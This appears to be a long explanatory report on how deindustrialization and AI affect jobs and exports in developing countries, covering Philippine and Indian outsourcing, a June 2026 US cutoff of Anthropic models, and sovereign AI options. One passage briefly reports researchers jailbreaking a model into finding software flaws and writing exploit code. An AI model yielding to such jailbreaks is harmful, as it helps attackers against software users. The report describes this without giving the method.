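Rodrik once urged African governments to industrialize, but he now thinks few can do it on the East Asian scale. In a column for Social Europe, he writes that exporting now takes skills and technology that poor countries lack because they are poor. He expects attempts to copy East Asia to produce, at best, a small group of efficient exporters alongside a workforce that gains little. Mexico, his main example, has increased its manufactured exports more than tenfold since 1994, while economy-wide productivity has declined.

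By Rodrik's rough estimate, 1.5 billion of the 2 billion workers in developing countries do work that neither requires a university education nor faces foreign competition. They include subsistence farmers, street vendors, shop assistants, cooks and casual laborers. If manufacturing's share of all 2 billion jobs rose by 1.5 points, as it did in developing Asia between 2010 and 2018, factories would gain 30 million workers, equal to 2 percent of the 1.5 billion. Rodrik therefore wants governments to help people become more productive in the services they already provide.

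Ten years earlier, he had explained why this would be hard. Exportable services, such as software and finance, need educated workers, and most others, such as barbering, depend on local incomes.

Evidence from India has made Rodrik more hopeful. He reports that Tianyu Fan, Michael Peters and Fabrizio Zilibotti found that India's growth came mainly from higher productivity in consumer services for local markets, such as shops and restaurants. The software and call-center exports the country is known for mattered less. In their 2023 paper, they also found that well-off city dwellers received most of the benefit. India's experience is therefore better evidence that services can raise a country's income than that they will help the poorest workers.

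Rodrik favors modest, practical policies, such as a program in Bogotá that shortened the supply chain for street vendors and software for community health workers in India. If a vendor who sells $20 of fruit a day can buy it for $13 instead of $15, she earns $7 instead of $5 without needing more customers. Rodrik also suggests AI tools for small businesses, although the one tested in the Kenyan trial helped only the stronger shops. In Levy Yeyati's model, such tools would also have to be cheap for the country to gain. Rodrik accepts that service-based growth will be slower than factory-based growth.

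### The case for staying with factories

Supporters of industry think Rodrik has given up too soon. In UNU-WIDER's *New data reveals developing economies are bucking trend of de-industrialization* (2021), a press release about the Groningen data, Gaaitzen de Vries describes Africa's recovery as a message of hope. UNU-WIDER advises governments not to give up on manufacturing. Their strongest evidence comes from countries such as Vietnam and Cambodia, which added factory jobs while others were losing them.

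Nobuya Haraguchi and his co-authors, whose 2017 paper Kunst discusses, blame China's entry into world markets for other countries' difficulties. They expect room for newcomers as China moves into more advanced industries. China's factories now employ 31 million fewer people than in 2011, according to Rodrik, but he doubts that the jobs will move abroad. Kunst points out that China bought more than a third of the world's industrial robots in 2017. Even if all 31 million jobs went to Africa, they would absorb less than three years of new job seekers, since 12 million young people start looking for work there each year.

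China is not leaving manufacturing either. Manufacturing's share of the country's output has fallen from about 32 percent in the mid-2000s to under 25 percent, but Baldwin (2026) argues in *China's Phantom Deindustrialisation* that this decline is not real. A falling share can mislead partly because the whole economy may be growing, and a quarter of an economy that has tripled in size is more than twice as large as 32 percent of the original.

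*Scarce or Missed Opportunities?* (2026), a study of Latin America, separates the number of new manufactured products a country could plausibly have made from the share it did make. A country that could have made 50 new products but made 5 needs better industrial policy, while one that could have made only 6 and made 5 needs another strategy. Manufacturing's share of jobs does not show which situation a country is in.

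Supporters also point to export earnings, which productivity statistics do not measure. Exporting shirts earns a country the dollars to pay for fuel, medicines and AI services, while more efficient restaurants do not bring in dollars unless the country attracts tourists. Even if services catch up faster, a poor country still needs something to sell abroad. That is a good reason to keep some factories, but it does not mean that they will employ most of the people leaving farms.

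### What this history can say about AI

In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, automation abroad hurts a poor country by lowering the price of what it sells. The decline of factory work is a precedent for this loss, but how much of the decline happened this way is uncertain. China's huge supply of cheap labor would have pushed down prices even with older machinery, and the end of tariffs closed many firms that had never been competitive. Attributing the whole decline to technology would overestimate what AI is likely to do.

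Machines and ordinary software took over tasks with fixed rules, such as payroll and repetitive assembly, but Rodrik expects AI to affect work that depends on judgment, including writing reports, programming, reading medical images and solving customers' problems. Poor countries have fewer such jobs than rich ones, so the direct losses should be smaller. But office jobs are among the few formal jobs in these countries, and the clerks in Kunst's data were already losing ground before generative AI existed.

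In Rodrik's model, progress in a small trading country's own factories creates jobs because it makes each worker more productive. The model is less reassuring about an AI system that does the whole task, because the worker becomes unnecessary and the firm may expand without hiring anyone.

Rodrik's comparison of jobs and output could still be useful for AI. If a country's accounting firms handle more work with fewer people, automation at home is the likely cause, and slowing it might protect some workers. If both the work and the jobs disappear, clients are probably buying elsewhere, and limiting automation at home would speed up the loss. Statisticians would need to separate local from foreign clients, and like Rodrik, they would have difficulty telling cheaper technology abroad from cheaper labor.

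## Is AI removing exported office work?

Some services can be exported as easily as goods. A bank in Ohio can pay people in Manila to answer its customers' calls and people in Bengaluru to write its software. This trade, often called outsourcing, gave the Philippines, India and several smaller countries formal jobs and foreign currency without factories. The work is largely reading, writing and talking, which AI now does cheaply. Call centers worldwide have been losing jobs since the end of 2023, but the Philippine industry is still growing.

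### How economists estimate exposure

Most forecasts of job losses start from exposure, meaning how much of a job AI could do or help with. The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* describes the usual method, in which economists list the tasks in each job, score how well AI could do each one, and combine the scores into an exposure score for the job. They then use labor force surveys to count the people in each job.

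The International Labour Organization's index scores 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations for exposure to AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a payroll clerk's four main tasks scored 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, AI might take over the whole job because all four scores are high. A nurse's record-keeping might also score 0.8, but giving injections, dressing wounds and lifting patients might score only 0.1 each. AI could help her with the records, and she would keep the job.

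Other research teams score tasks differently but rank occupations in much the same order. The cutoff for counting an occupation as exposed matters more than the scoring method. The World Bank counts about a quarter of occupations as exposed, while some economists count the half that score above the median. Outlook Business' *Economic Survey Flags Risks to India's IT Cost Advantage* attributes to the International Labour Organization an estimate that automation and AI put up to 70 percent of India's jobs at high risk.

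According to the foreword of the World Bank's 2026 report, AI could automate fewer than a tenth of jobs in developing economies and more than a third in high-income ones, and could enhance one job in six in developing economies. But the detailed estimates for automation, cited earlier, are only 4.5 and 14.2 percent respectively. The foreword's figure for high-income economies seems to include jobs that AI would only assist. The same total for developing economies is about 21 percent, so the gap is roughly three to one for automation and less than two to one overall.

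### What the estimates leave out

A job can be exposed to AI without anyone using AI to do it. The World Bank expects slower job losses in developing countries partly because firms there use less AI. That makes sense for a clerk in Lagos who works for a Nigerian bank, but the job of an agent in Manila who answers calls for an American bank depends on whether that bank uses AI.

The World Bank's survey found that 10 percent of firms in developing countries and 24 percent in the United States use AI agents and process automation. If a country had 100,000 clerks serving local firms and 100,000 serving American ones, and every firm that adopted these tools stopped needing its clerks, the first group would lose 10,000 jobs and the second 24,000. Consistent with this, the Manila Bulletin (2025) reports a World Bank finding that the Philippines faces a higher risk of displacement than its income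 level would suggest.

Exposure scores also leave out price. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of a call answered by a person at $2 to $10, compared with pennies for AI. But according to the post, several companies dismissed their call center workers and soon rehired them, and customers strongly prefer to talk to people.

The indexes score each task separately, but much of a clerk's work lies in connecting tasks, such as looking up an account, deciding on a refund, entering it and writing to the customer. An AI agent that can carry out the whole sequence threatens jobs that looked safe when AI could do only one step at a time.

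In a World Bank sensitivity test, about 25 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries would be exposed to AI by 2035 if 2.5 percent of the remaining unexposed occupations became exposed each year. At 10 percent a year, more than half would be. These are illustrations rather than forecasts, and the 10 percent scenario assumes that AI learns to do manual work.

### Falling employment worldwide, slower growth in the Philippines

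The best worldwide count is in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data company Revelio Labs in October 2026. It puts call center employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

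The Philippines has so far escaped the decline. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, and the industry association says contact centers and business process firms added about 60,000 workers that year.

An industry can shrink worldwide while growing in one country. Suppose an American company has 1,000 agents in Ohio. AI starts handling half of their calls, and the company moves the remaining jobs to Manila. World employment falls by 500, while Philippine employment rises by 500. If AI later takes half of the remaining calls, Manila loses 250 jobs, and the company has no Ohio jobs left to move there. Growth in the Philippines is therefore weak evidence that AI is harmless, since that growth might come from the same cost-cutting that will later reduce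 employment there.

Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* reports that the industry association has lowered its forecast for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million. The low end is below the 2025 level. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Revenue growth | Employment growth | Growth in revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
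| 2023 | 9.2% | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| 2025 | 5.0% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 5.3% | 3.6% | 1.6% |

Between 2023 and 2025, revenue growth and employment growth both fell by about four points, so hiring slowed because sales did. These figures do not support Nearshore Americas' view that the difference between revenue and employment growth is mainly due to automation. The 2026 forecast looks more like automation, because sales growth rises slightly while hiring slows further.

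But revenue is an imperfect measure of work. If AI pushes prices down by 5 percent and a center handles 10 percent more calls, its revenue rises by only 4.5 percent. Clients also increasingly pay for results instead of hours. A center that solves 1,000 problems a day at $2 each takes in $2,000 whether it employs 20 agents or 12.

Headcounts may also understate job losses. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without formally dismissing them. Labor unions say thousands of outsourcing workers are on floating status. Former employees of TTEC, an American company, blame their job losses on a client that ended its contract, which could happen with or without AI.

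Smaller exporters may be more vulnerable. Sharma (2026), in *QA*, reports that Jamaica's industry association called back its founding president in July 2026 to revive the sector and win back 10,000 jobs. Jamaica has about 2.8 million people, so a loss of 10,000 jobs there is proportionally similar to a loss of about 400,000 in the Philippines. AI could have caused the loss, but so could competition from cheaper locations.

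### How AI could add to exports

AI might also increase this trade. The economist Emma Harrington, quoted in Fortune, thinks companies can trade labor across borders more easily when software removes language barriers. International trade in goods on eBay rose by 17.5 percent when the site introduced machine translation. But better translation would help every country with cheap labor. A company that now pays for English speakers in Manila could hire people in Hanoi instead, and the Philippines would lose part of its advantage even as total trade grew.

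Studies of AI's effect on outsourcing disagree. A 2021 study by Stapleton and O'Kane, cited by the World Bank, found that AI increased outsourcing, but it predates ChatGPT. A 2026 study by Bastos and Nayyar found no measurable effect. The most alarming figure comes from a large online freelance platform, whose clients sent 39 percent fewer jobs to developing countries in 2025, with the steepest falls in work that AI could take over. The drop in freelance work is probably an early sign of what will happen to other outsourced work, because clients can stop buying it without breaking a long contract or moving a bank's customer records. For the same reason, it may overstate the effect on call centers.

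AI also creates some office work. In 2023, Kenyan gig workers earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour labeling data to train frontier models, when the legal minimum was about $1.20. At that pay, these jobs are a poor substitute for a call center career.

### India's software firms

Indian software companies grew by selling foreign clients the time of skilled but relatively cheap programmers. India's Economic Survey warns that clients who relied on India for most of their work may no longer need to. It adds that if Indian firms are slow to adapt, AI risks "hollowing out India's core value proposition." The warning is about the future, and the Survey does not support it with sales or employment figures for the industry.

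The clearest sign of change so far is in hiring. Indian software firms have recruited fewer new graduates in recent years, according to Outlook Business, which gives no numbers. The World Bank reports that generative AI reduced monthly postings in India for the white-collar jobs it can most easily replace, and that entry-level workers were hit hardest. But in the first half of 2025, India also had the highest share of postings asking for AI skills among middle-income countries. New graduates may not have those skills, so the demand for them won't necessarily make up for the drop in entry-level hiring.

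Phil Fersht, who heads the advisory firm HFS Research, told Outlook Business that pricing is part of the problem. Suppose a firm bills a client $5 million a year for 100 programmers, and AI lets 20 do the same work. If rivals offer the work for $2 million, the firm can match them and lose $3 million in revenue, or keep its price and perhaps lose the client. Fersht recommends developing AI products separately from the existing business and says few Indian companies have moved aggressively.

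Even a successful change could therefore leave the industry with fewer jobs. The firm in the example would keep its client and earn $100,000 per programmer instead of $50,000, but 80 people would have to find other work unless the lower price brought in four more contracts of the same size.

### AI or weak demand?

Call centers began to shrink when chatbots were spreading, but interest rates in rich countries were also high then, and many companies were cutting costs. Separating these causes requires comparing jobs that AI affects with similar jobs that it doesn't.

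The most useful comparison for exporters is a World Bank analysis of job postings by about 196,000 firms in South Asia before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The World Bank measured how exposed each firm's work was to AI. Fairly high exposure, compared with fairly low exposure, was associated with a 1.6 percent drop in postings. Monthly listings fell by about 20 percent for the white-collar occupations most exposed to AI and easiest for it to replace.

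The effect was larger among subsidiaries of foreign companies and firms with customers abroad than among purely local firms. This could be because foreign clients were automating or because they were short of money. The difference between occupations is stronger evidence for AI, because a client that is short of money has less reason to cut only replaceable office jobs, though firms may cut routine jobs first in any downturn.

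In a study of 84 economies, the World Bank found that ChatGPT sharply reduced job postings in rich countries for work that AI could replace. The average effect elsewhere was small and could be due to chance, but it is weak evidence about exporters, who are a small part of most developing economies.

India's Economic Survey, using American data from 2016 to 2025, found that employment in professional, business and information services has responded less to economic growth since December 2022, after allowing for wages and interest rates. If 1 percent growth used to create 10 jobs in these services, for instance, it might now create seven. In the rest of the private sector, the relationship between growth and employment barely changed.

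The comparison with other sectors makes a general slowdown an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out causes specific to office work, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The Survey's economists present the result as a structural change rather than as an effect of AI.

Remote work is one such cause. Outsource Accelerator reports on *The Broken Ladder*, a study of 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The junior share of new hires fell 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. A job's suitability for remote work predicted the decline better than its exposure to AI did. This might even be good news for poorer countries, since people there can often do jobs that can be done from home.

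None of these studies covers call centers in the Philippines. Employment data by age could show whether young workers are losing ground there, as they are in American occupations exposed to AI, but according to Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO*, nobody has published such data for Philippine outsourcing. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that AI has reduced hiring for routine office work in South Asia, especially at the entry level. It is unknown how much of the worldwide fall in call center jobs is due to AI.

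### Why a small industry can matter

Outsourcing employs about 4 percent of Philippine workers, and few countries have a share that high. Losing some of these jobs would barely change national employment figures, but the industry's revenue equals about 8 percent of the country's output. Some of that revenue pays for imported equipment or becomes profit for foreign owners, so the industry's contribution to the economy is smaller, though still large for its share of employment.

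Other countries have the same imbalance between jobs and growth. According to the World Bank, information technology, professional services and finance provided 2 percent of Kenya's jobs but 19 percent of its growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have promoted themselves as exporters of services to their region. In parts of that region, more than a quarter of young people in the labor force are unemployed, many of them educated, and private employers create few formal jobs.

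A country that loses outsourcing jobs can lose much more in foreign currency than its workers lose in wages. In the Philippines, each outsourcing worker brings in about $21,000 a year, so if 10,000 of them lose their jobs, annual export revenue falls by $210 million. If 30 percent of that revenue had gone to imports and foreign profits, the net loss of foreign currency is $147 million. If the workers earned $6,000 a year and find local jobs at $4,000, their combined wages fall by $20 million. The country therefore loses about seven times as much foreign currency as wages, and has to import less or export something else.

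A drop in export earnings also lowers the incomes of people who never worked in a call center. In Levy Yeyati's model, a country that spends 40 percent of its income on tradable goods loses $2.50 of income for every dollar of lost export earnings if displaced workers find no other paid work. The actual loss would be smaller because most displaced workers would find some work, often informal.

### A comparison with factory jobs

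Office exports never employed people on the scale that factories did. Manufacturing's share of jobs peaked at between 16 and 19 percent in Rodrik and Kunst's estimates, about four times outsourcing's share in the Philippines. Factories hired people who had not finished primary school, while call centers generally hire people with good English and more education. Losing this work would first hurt educated young people in cities, and then less educated workers as former call center agents took sales and shop jobs that those workers might otherwise have had.

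In both cases, routine jobs seem to be the most vulnerable. Kunst found that the decline in factory employment was mainly among machine operators, laborers and clerks, whose jobs had been a way into formal work. New agents and junior programmers hold a similar position in offices. AI might let experienced agents handle more difficult calls, but agents need beginners' jobs to gain that experience.

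Rodrik's test for factories compares jobs with output. In the Philippines, sales and employment in exported office work are both still rising, unlike in Latin American manufacturing, where jobs and output both fell as a share of the economy. Only the 2026 forecast suggests that Philippine firms are learning to sell more with fewer people. If foreign clients began to handle their own calls with AI, Philippine sales would fall along with the jobs.

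As in premature deindustrialization, the loss could also come from fewer new jobs rather than widespread layoffs. The Philippine association has cut its 2028 forecast by 360,000 to 650,000 jobs, even though the industry may never have a year of mass layoffs. Countries that planned to follow the Philippines would lose the most, since their industries may stop growing long before they employ 4 percent of workers.

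## What happens when access to foreign AI is cut off?

A call center in Manila that automates half its calls to keep its American clients will probably rent the software from an American company. Levy Yeyati's model covers the risk that such a supplier will raise its price once local people are out of practice. In June 2026 the US government created a different problem by ordering a supplier to stop serving foreigners, although the supplier wanted to keep selling to them.

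### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that both models were now subject to export controls, so the company needed a license to provide them to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered the company's own foreign employees.

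Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026), a software developer who was sending Fable 5 a test message every minute, got a last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message at 9:59, which was 7:29 on Saturday morning in Delhi. Customers who reached the models through large cloud companies also lost access. Anthropic's older models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic recommended in the error message.

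The government cited national security. Its letter is not public, and Tech Policy Press describes the reasons as contested. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that less capable models, including rivals', could do the same.

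On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before, so paying customers got back a slightly more restrictive product.

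### Reactions in India and other importing countries

The order caused alarm in India, which is Anthropic's second-largest market according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026). Proposals included a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year for Indian AI, almost five times what the government had allocated to the entire IndiaAI Mission, its program of subsidized computing and model development. Within days, the government asked its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, to find the gaps in the country's AI self-reliance, according to *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar).

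Indian business leaders disagreed about how to respond. Outlook Business reports that Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, and Mohandas Pai, formerly of Infosys, warned against relying on foreign AI. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, who chairs the Tata group, wanted India to concentrate on applications. The chief executive of Sarvam, a start-up that trains Indian models and so had a stake in the outcome, told users not to confuse access with ownership, according to Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026).

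Yadav (2026) argued in *The fable lesson* that India's real protection is its market, which no global AI company can ignore. This is close to the Economic Survey's bargaining plan, but the events of June 2026 are evidence against relying on the market to keep access. Anthropic did not want to lose its Indian customers, but the Commerce Department made the decision, and it earns no money from them. India may still be able to use its market to get better prices or local-language features, which companies can grant on their own.

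The order also affected American allies. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI instead. A few companies had already done so. *Anthropic's move to India* (Aishwarya Lakshmi T, 2026) reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its Claude work to China's DeepSeek during the shutdown. Anthropic's older models were still available, so Lindy's reasons probably included price or distrust.

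### What a longer cutoff could cost

The case is weak evidence of how much damage a serious cutoff would do. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few firms could have come to depend on it, and a nearly new substitute from the same company was still available. *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026), published the day after the order, reported no direct impact in India at that point. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in Britain, do mention businesses whose work stopped partway through a task.

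The episode shows that a government can end access within hours, without notice and usually without compensation from the supplier. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it. Woodward and Rogoyski answer the objection that the June episode may have been an aberration by arguing that governments tend to reuse an instrument once they have tried it. They point to an American executive order from the same month that set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release. China could also restrict its companies' models.

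The cost to a firm depends mostly on how long the cutoff lasts and what it can use in the meantime. If an outsourcing firm loses $20,000 for each day without AI, an 18-day interruption like the one in June would cost it $360,000. With a 5 percent chance of such a cutoff each year, protection would be worth about $18,000 a year. A six-month interruption would cost $3.6 million, making protection worth $180,000 a year. If the firm could use an older model that prevented nine-tenths of the loss, both the losses and the value of protection would fall by nine-tenths. The 5 percent is an assumption, since nobody can estimate the real chance from one case.

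### Renting, running and training

Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish controlling where a model runs from being able to train one. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and a country controls inference if it holds the model's weights and has computers to run them on. Training a frontier model is far more expensive. The table's costs for domestic computers and adapted models are their rough estimates.

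| Remedy | Rough cost | Protects against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second rented model from another company | Connecting and testing it | Loss of one supplier | One government can bar several suppliers at once |
| An open-weight model on domestic computers | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a government network | Withdrawal of any rented model | The model ages, and its developer may not release the next one |
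| An open-weight model adapted to national languages | Less than $10 million per model | Foreign suppliers' neglect of local needs | No protection from a cutoff unless the country can also run it |
| A frontier model trained at home | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Exclusion from the newest capabilities | Dependence on imported chips |

Processing data inside the country is not enough to control inference. Anthropic now serves Indian customers from Amazon's data centers in India, which may satisfy rules about where data goes. But Anthropic keeps the weights, so an American order like the one in June could stop the service just as quickly.

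### Buying from several suppliers

The World Bank advises developing countries to use several suppliers and make their systems interchangeable. It cites the payment networks UPI in India and Pix in Brazil as examples to follow. Banks and apps on UPI follow the same rules for sending money, so a shopper can change payment apps without changing banks. A firm can change AI suppliers in a similar way if its software sends requests in a standard format and it keeps its instructions, documents and test cases in its own files.

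Switching between AI models is harder than switching between payment apps, because two models may answer the same question differently. A welfare office that uses AI to read claims would need to test the substitute before a cutoff on, say, 200 old claims. If its staff agreed with the usual model on 190 of them and with the substitute on 170, the office would know it needed more people to check claims during a cutoff. Without the test, it would learn this only after wrongly turning families away.

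The choice of the second supplier matters more than the number of suppliers. Buying Fable 5 through two cloud companies would not have helped in June, while an account with OpenAI would have been enough. An order against all American companies would make both arrangements fail. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 400. If four of those five percentage points come from orders that would stop both suppliers, the chance is about 1 in 25.

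Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus an open-weight model as a fallback. In practice that means one American and one Chinese supplier, which could conflict with the terms of a partnership with the United States. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. A country that makes a similar deal gets more secure access to American models but loses some of its protection if that access is cut off.

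### Open-weight models as a hedge

No government can remotely switch off a model that a ministry has already downloaded and runs on its own machines. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best proprietary ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers examined the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 reached the end in one attempt out of ten, and the strongest proprietary models did so in six or seven.

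Kimi K3 completed about 60 percent as many steps as its American rivals, but finished the whole job only about a sixth as often. The gap therefore depends heavily on the task. A fallback that answers customers' questions nearly as well as the usual model may still fail at long jobs in which one mistake ruins the rest. The testers had also switched off the proprietary models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get weaker performance from those models on hacking tasks.

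Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips working together. India rents out subsidized chips at ₹65 an hour each, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). If suitable chips were available at that price, 64 of them would cost about ₹36 million a year, or roughly $400,000, before staff and software. An agency with 10 million requests a year would pay 4 cents per request, but one with 500,000 would pay 80 cents. Even against a six-month cutoff, this protection is worth only $180,000 a year to the outsourcing firm in the earlier example, so the firm should not buy it alone. Three such firms sharing the machines could justify the cost. A small model that runs on a laptop is a much cheaper fallback for tasks it can handle.

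Governments can restrict access to open models, so CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, goes too far when it argues that these models appeal to customers because no country can suddenly ban their use. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports from July 2026 that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Such rules could stop American cloud companies from hosting them, and many firms rent open models from a host instead of running them themselves. Beijing could also tell Chinese developers to stop publishing weights. Neither decision would erase weights already downloaded, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store their own copies, keep enough computers to run them, and regularly practice switching to them.

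### National and regional models

Small countries could not each support a team of AI engineers, so it suits them to pool the work of adapting an open-weight model, as with SEA-LION and Latam-GPT. A member country that holds the weights can keep using the model even if it loses access to foreign AI. But improving the regional model depends on foreign developers continuing to release better models to adapt.

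Sarvam went further and trained its own models, Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, using 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips and about $30 million, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) puts the price of one H100 in India at up to $40,000. At that price the chips would cost about $164 million, so the $30 million must cover only their use. A country without chips to borrow would have to spend much more.

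India is supporting 20 models from 12 start-ups. An official cited in Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) said some had reached up to 80 percent of the capacity of leading frontier models. The article does not name a test, and Kimi K3's results are a reason to ask which test was used. A model that is 80 percent as good on short questions could be much less useful for long tasks.

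In the same article, officials say the government may ask critical departments, such as defense, to avoid foreign frontier models completely. This would remove the risk of a sudden cutoff, but those departments would have to use a weaker system every day. If they kept a tested fallback instead, they would need the weaker system only during a cutoff. A complete ban makes more sense where the government also fears that a foreign company could see military secrets. It would be a poor rule for hospitals or farm advice, where a rented model may give better answers for years before anyone cuts off access.

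Domestic projects can also leave a country dependent on the same foreign suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of such projects by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which found that about 70 percent had at least one foreign partner and that four-fifths of those partners were American. A national data center with American chips and software would have kept an open-weight model running in June, but the country would still need American suppliers to expand the center.

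### Training frontier models and the supply of chips

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries with little AI capability cannot realistically train frontier models. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the scale leading developers now use, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. India's subsidized computing for 237 projects came to 9.3 million chip-hours by August 2026, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). A cluster of 100,000 similar chips could supply that in about four days.

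Staying at the frontier costs far more than reaching it once. The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020. A country that trained one such model a year, starting at $1 billion, would spend $56 billion in five years at the slower rate and $210 billion at the faster one. In Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI*, an Indian founder estimated that entering the race would cost more than $100 billion, a figure these totals help explain. The founder would not ask the government for even tens of billions, believing the money had better uses.

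Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal to others, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A national frontier model looks like a worse investment than Galileo, because a navigation satellite does the same job for years while a frontier model falls behind within months. They also point out that training a model to any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million in 2026, so a determined government can build a model that matches older ones if nobody will supply one.

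Chip supply can limit data center growth even when firms have enough money. In the Indian finance ministry's simulation of data centers, easier credit only made the chip shortage start sooner. Capacity grows by the number of chips that firms can pay for or the number they can get, whichever is smaller. If Indian firms can pay for 100,000 chips a year and suppliers will sell them 40,000, a subsidy that lets them pay for 150,000 adds no capacity. The *Frugal AI Framework* summarizes the ministry's Survey as finding that the constraint is chips rather than domestic funding, but this omits the early years of the simulation, when firms were short of finance.

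Buyers cannot easily switch suppliers during a chip shortage. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, estimates that one company supplies about 86 percent of AI chips and that Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced processors. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion for Brazil and Mexico. It finds that the models it considers would need far fewer than 50,000 chips, a proposed ceiling for exports, and that efficient hardware and electricity matter more. The two results are compatible because training one model of moderate size takes far fewer chips than a decade of expansion across a whole country. But the study on Brazil and Mexico assesses whether export rules would allow the purchase, not whether suppliers would have chips to sell.

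A chip embargo would take effect more slowly than a cutoff of access to a foreign model. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 less than five hours after the letter arrived. The IndiaAI Mission had about 38,000 chips in June 2026. If India could buy no more and a tenth of the working chips failed each year, about 30,800 would still be running after two years.

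## Can governments slow or steer adoption?

Many governments that worried about unemployment in the 1960s and 1970s also subsidized the use of machines in place of workers. State banks lent to large factories at low interest, overvalued currencies made imported machinery cheap, and tax laws rewarded spending on equipment but not on wages. Economists who studied these policies usually advised governments to stop subsidizing capital-intensive techniques before trying to promote others.

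Small government favors can together change which technique a firm chooses. In the cement-block example, the hand-operated works is cheaper at a wage of $300 a year and a 15 percent charge on equipment. Suppose the owner would have to import the machine but could buy hand molds from local workshops.

| Policy | Hand works, yearly cost | Machine works, yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| No favors | $18,000 | $21,000 |
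| Overvalued currency makes the imported machine 10% cheaper | $18,000 | $19,200 |
| Tax credit for 10% of the price of any equipment | $17,400 | $19,200 |
| Cheap loan lowers the charge from 15% to 13% | $17,200 | $18,600 |
| All three | $16,680 | $15,636 |

No single policy changes the owner's choice, but together they lead the owner to buy the machine and hire 30 fewer people. The central bank, the tax office and a state lender might each run one of these policies without meaning to choose a technique. Ending the favors would restore the hand works in this example, but real factories often chose machines for other reasons, such as the cost of supervising a large workforce. The advice to end such favors was therefore a sensible start, but it did not guarantee jobs.

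### What governments subsidize now

Tax breaks for data centers are the most visible current equivalent. India's 2026–27 budget offered one to foreign companies that sell cloud services (computing rented over the internet) from data centers in India. Their income would be free of Indian tax from the 2026–27 tax year to 2046–47, according to IANS's *Budget 2026–27 fuels India's rise as a global hub for cloud, AI Infrastructure* (2026). The companies must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, according to Takshashila Institution's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* (2026). The budget also set a standard profit margin for data center services that the tax office will generally accept without a detailed audit.

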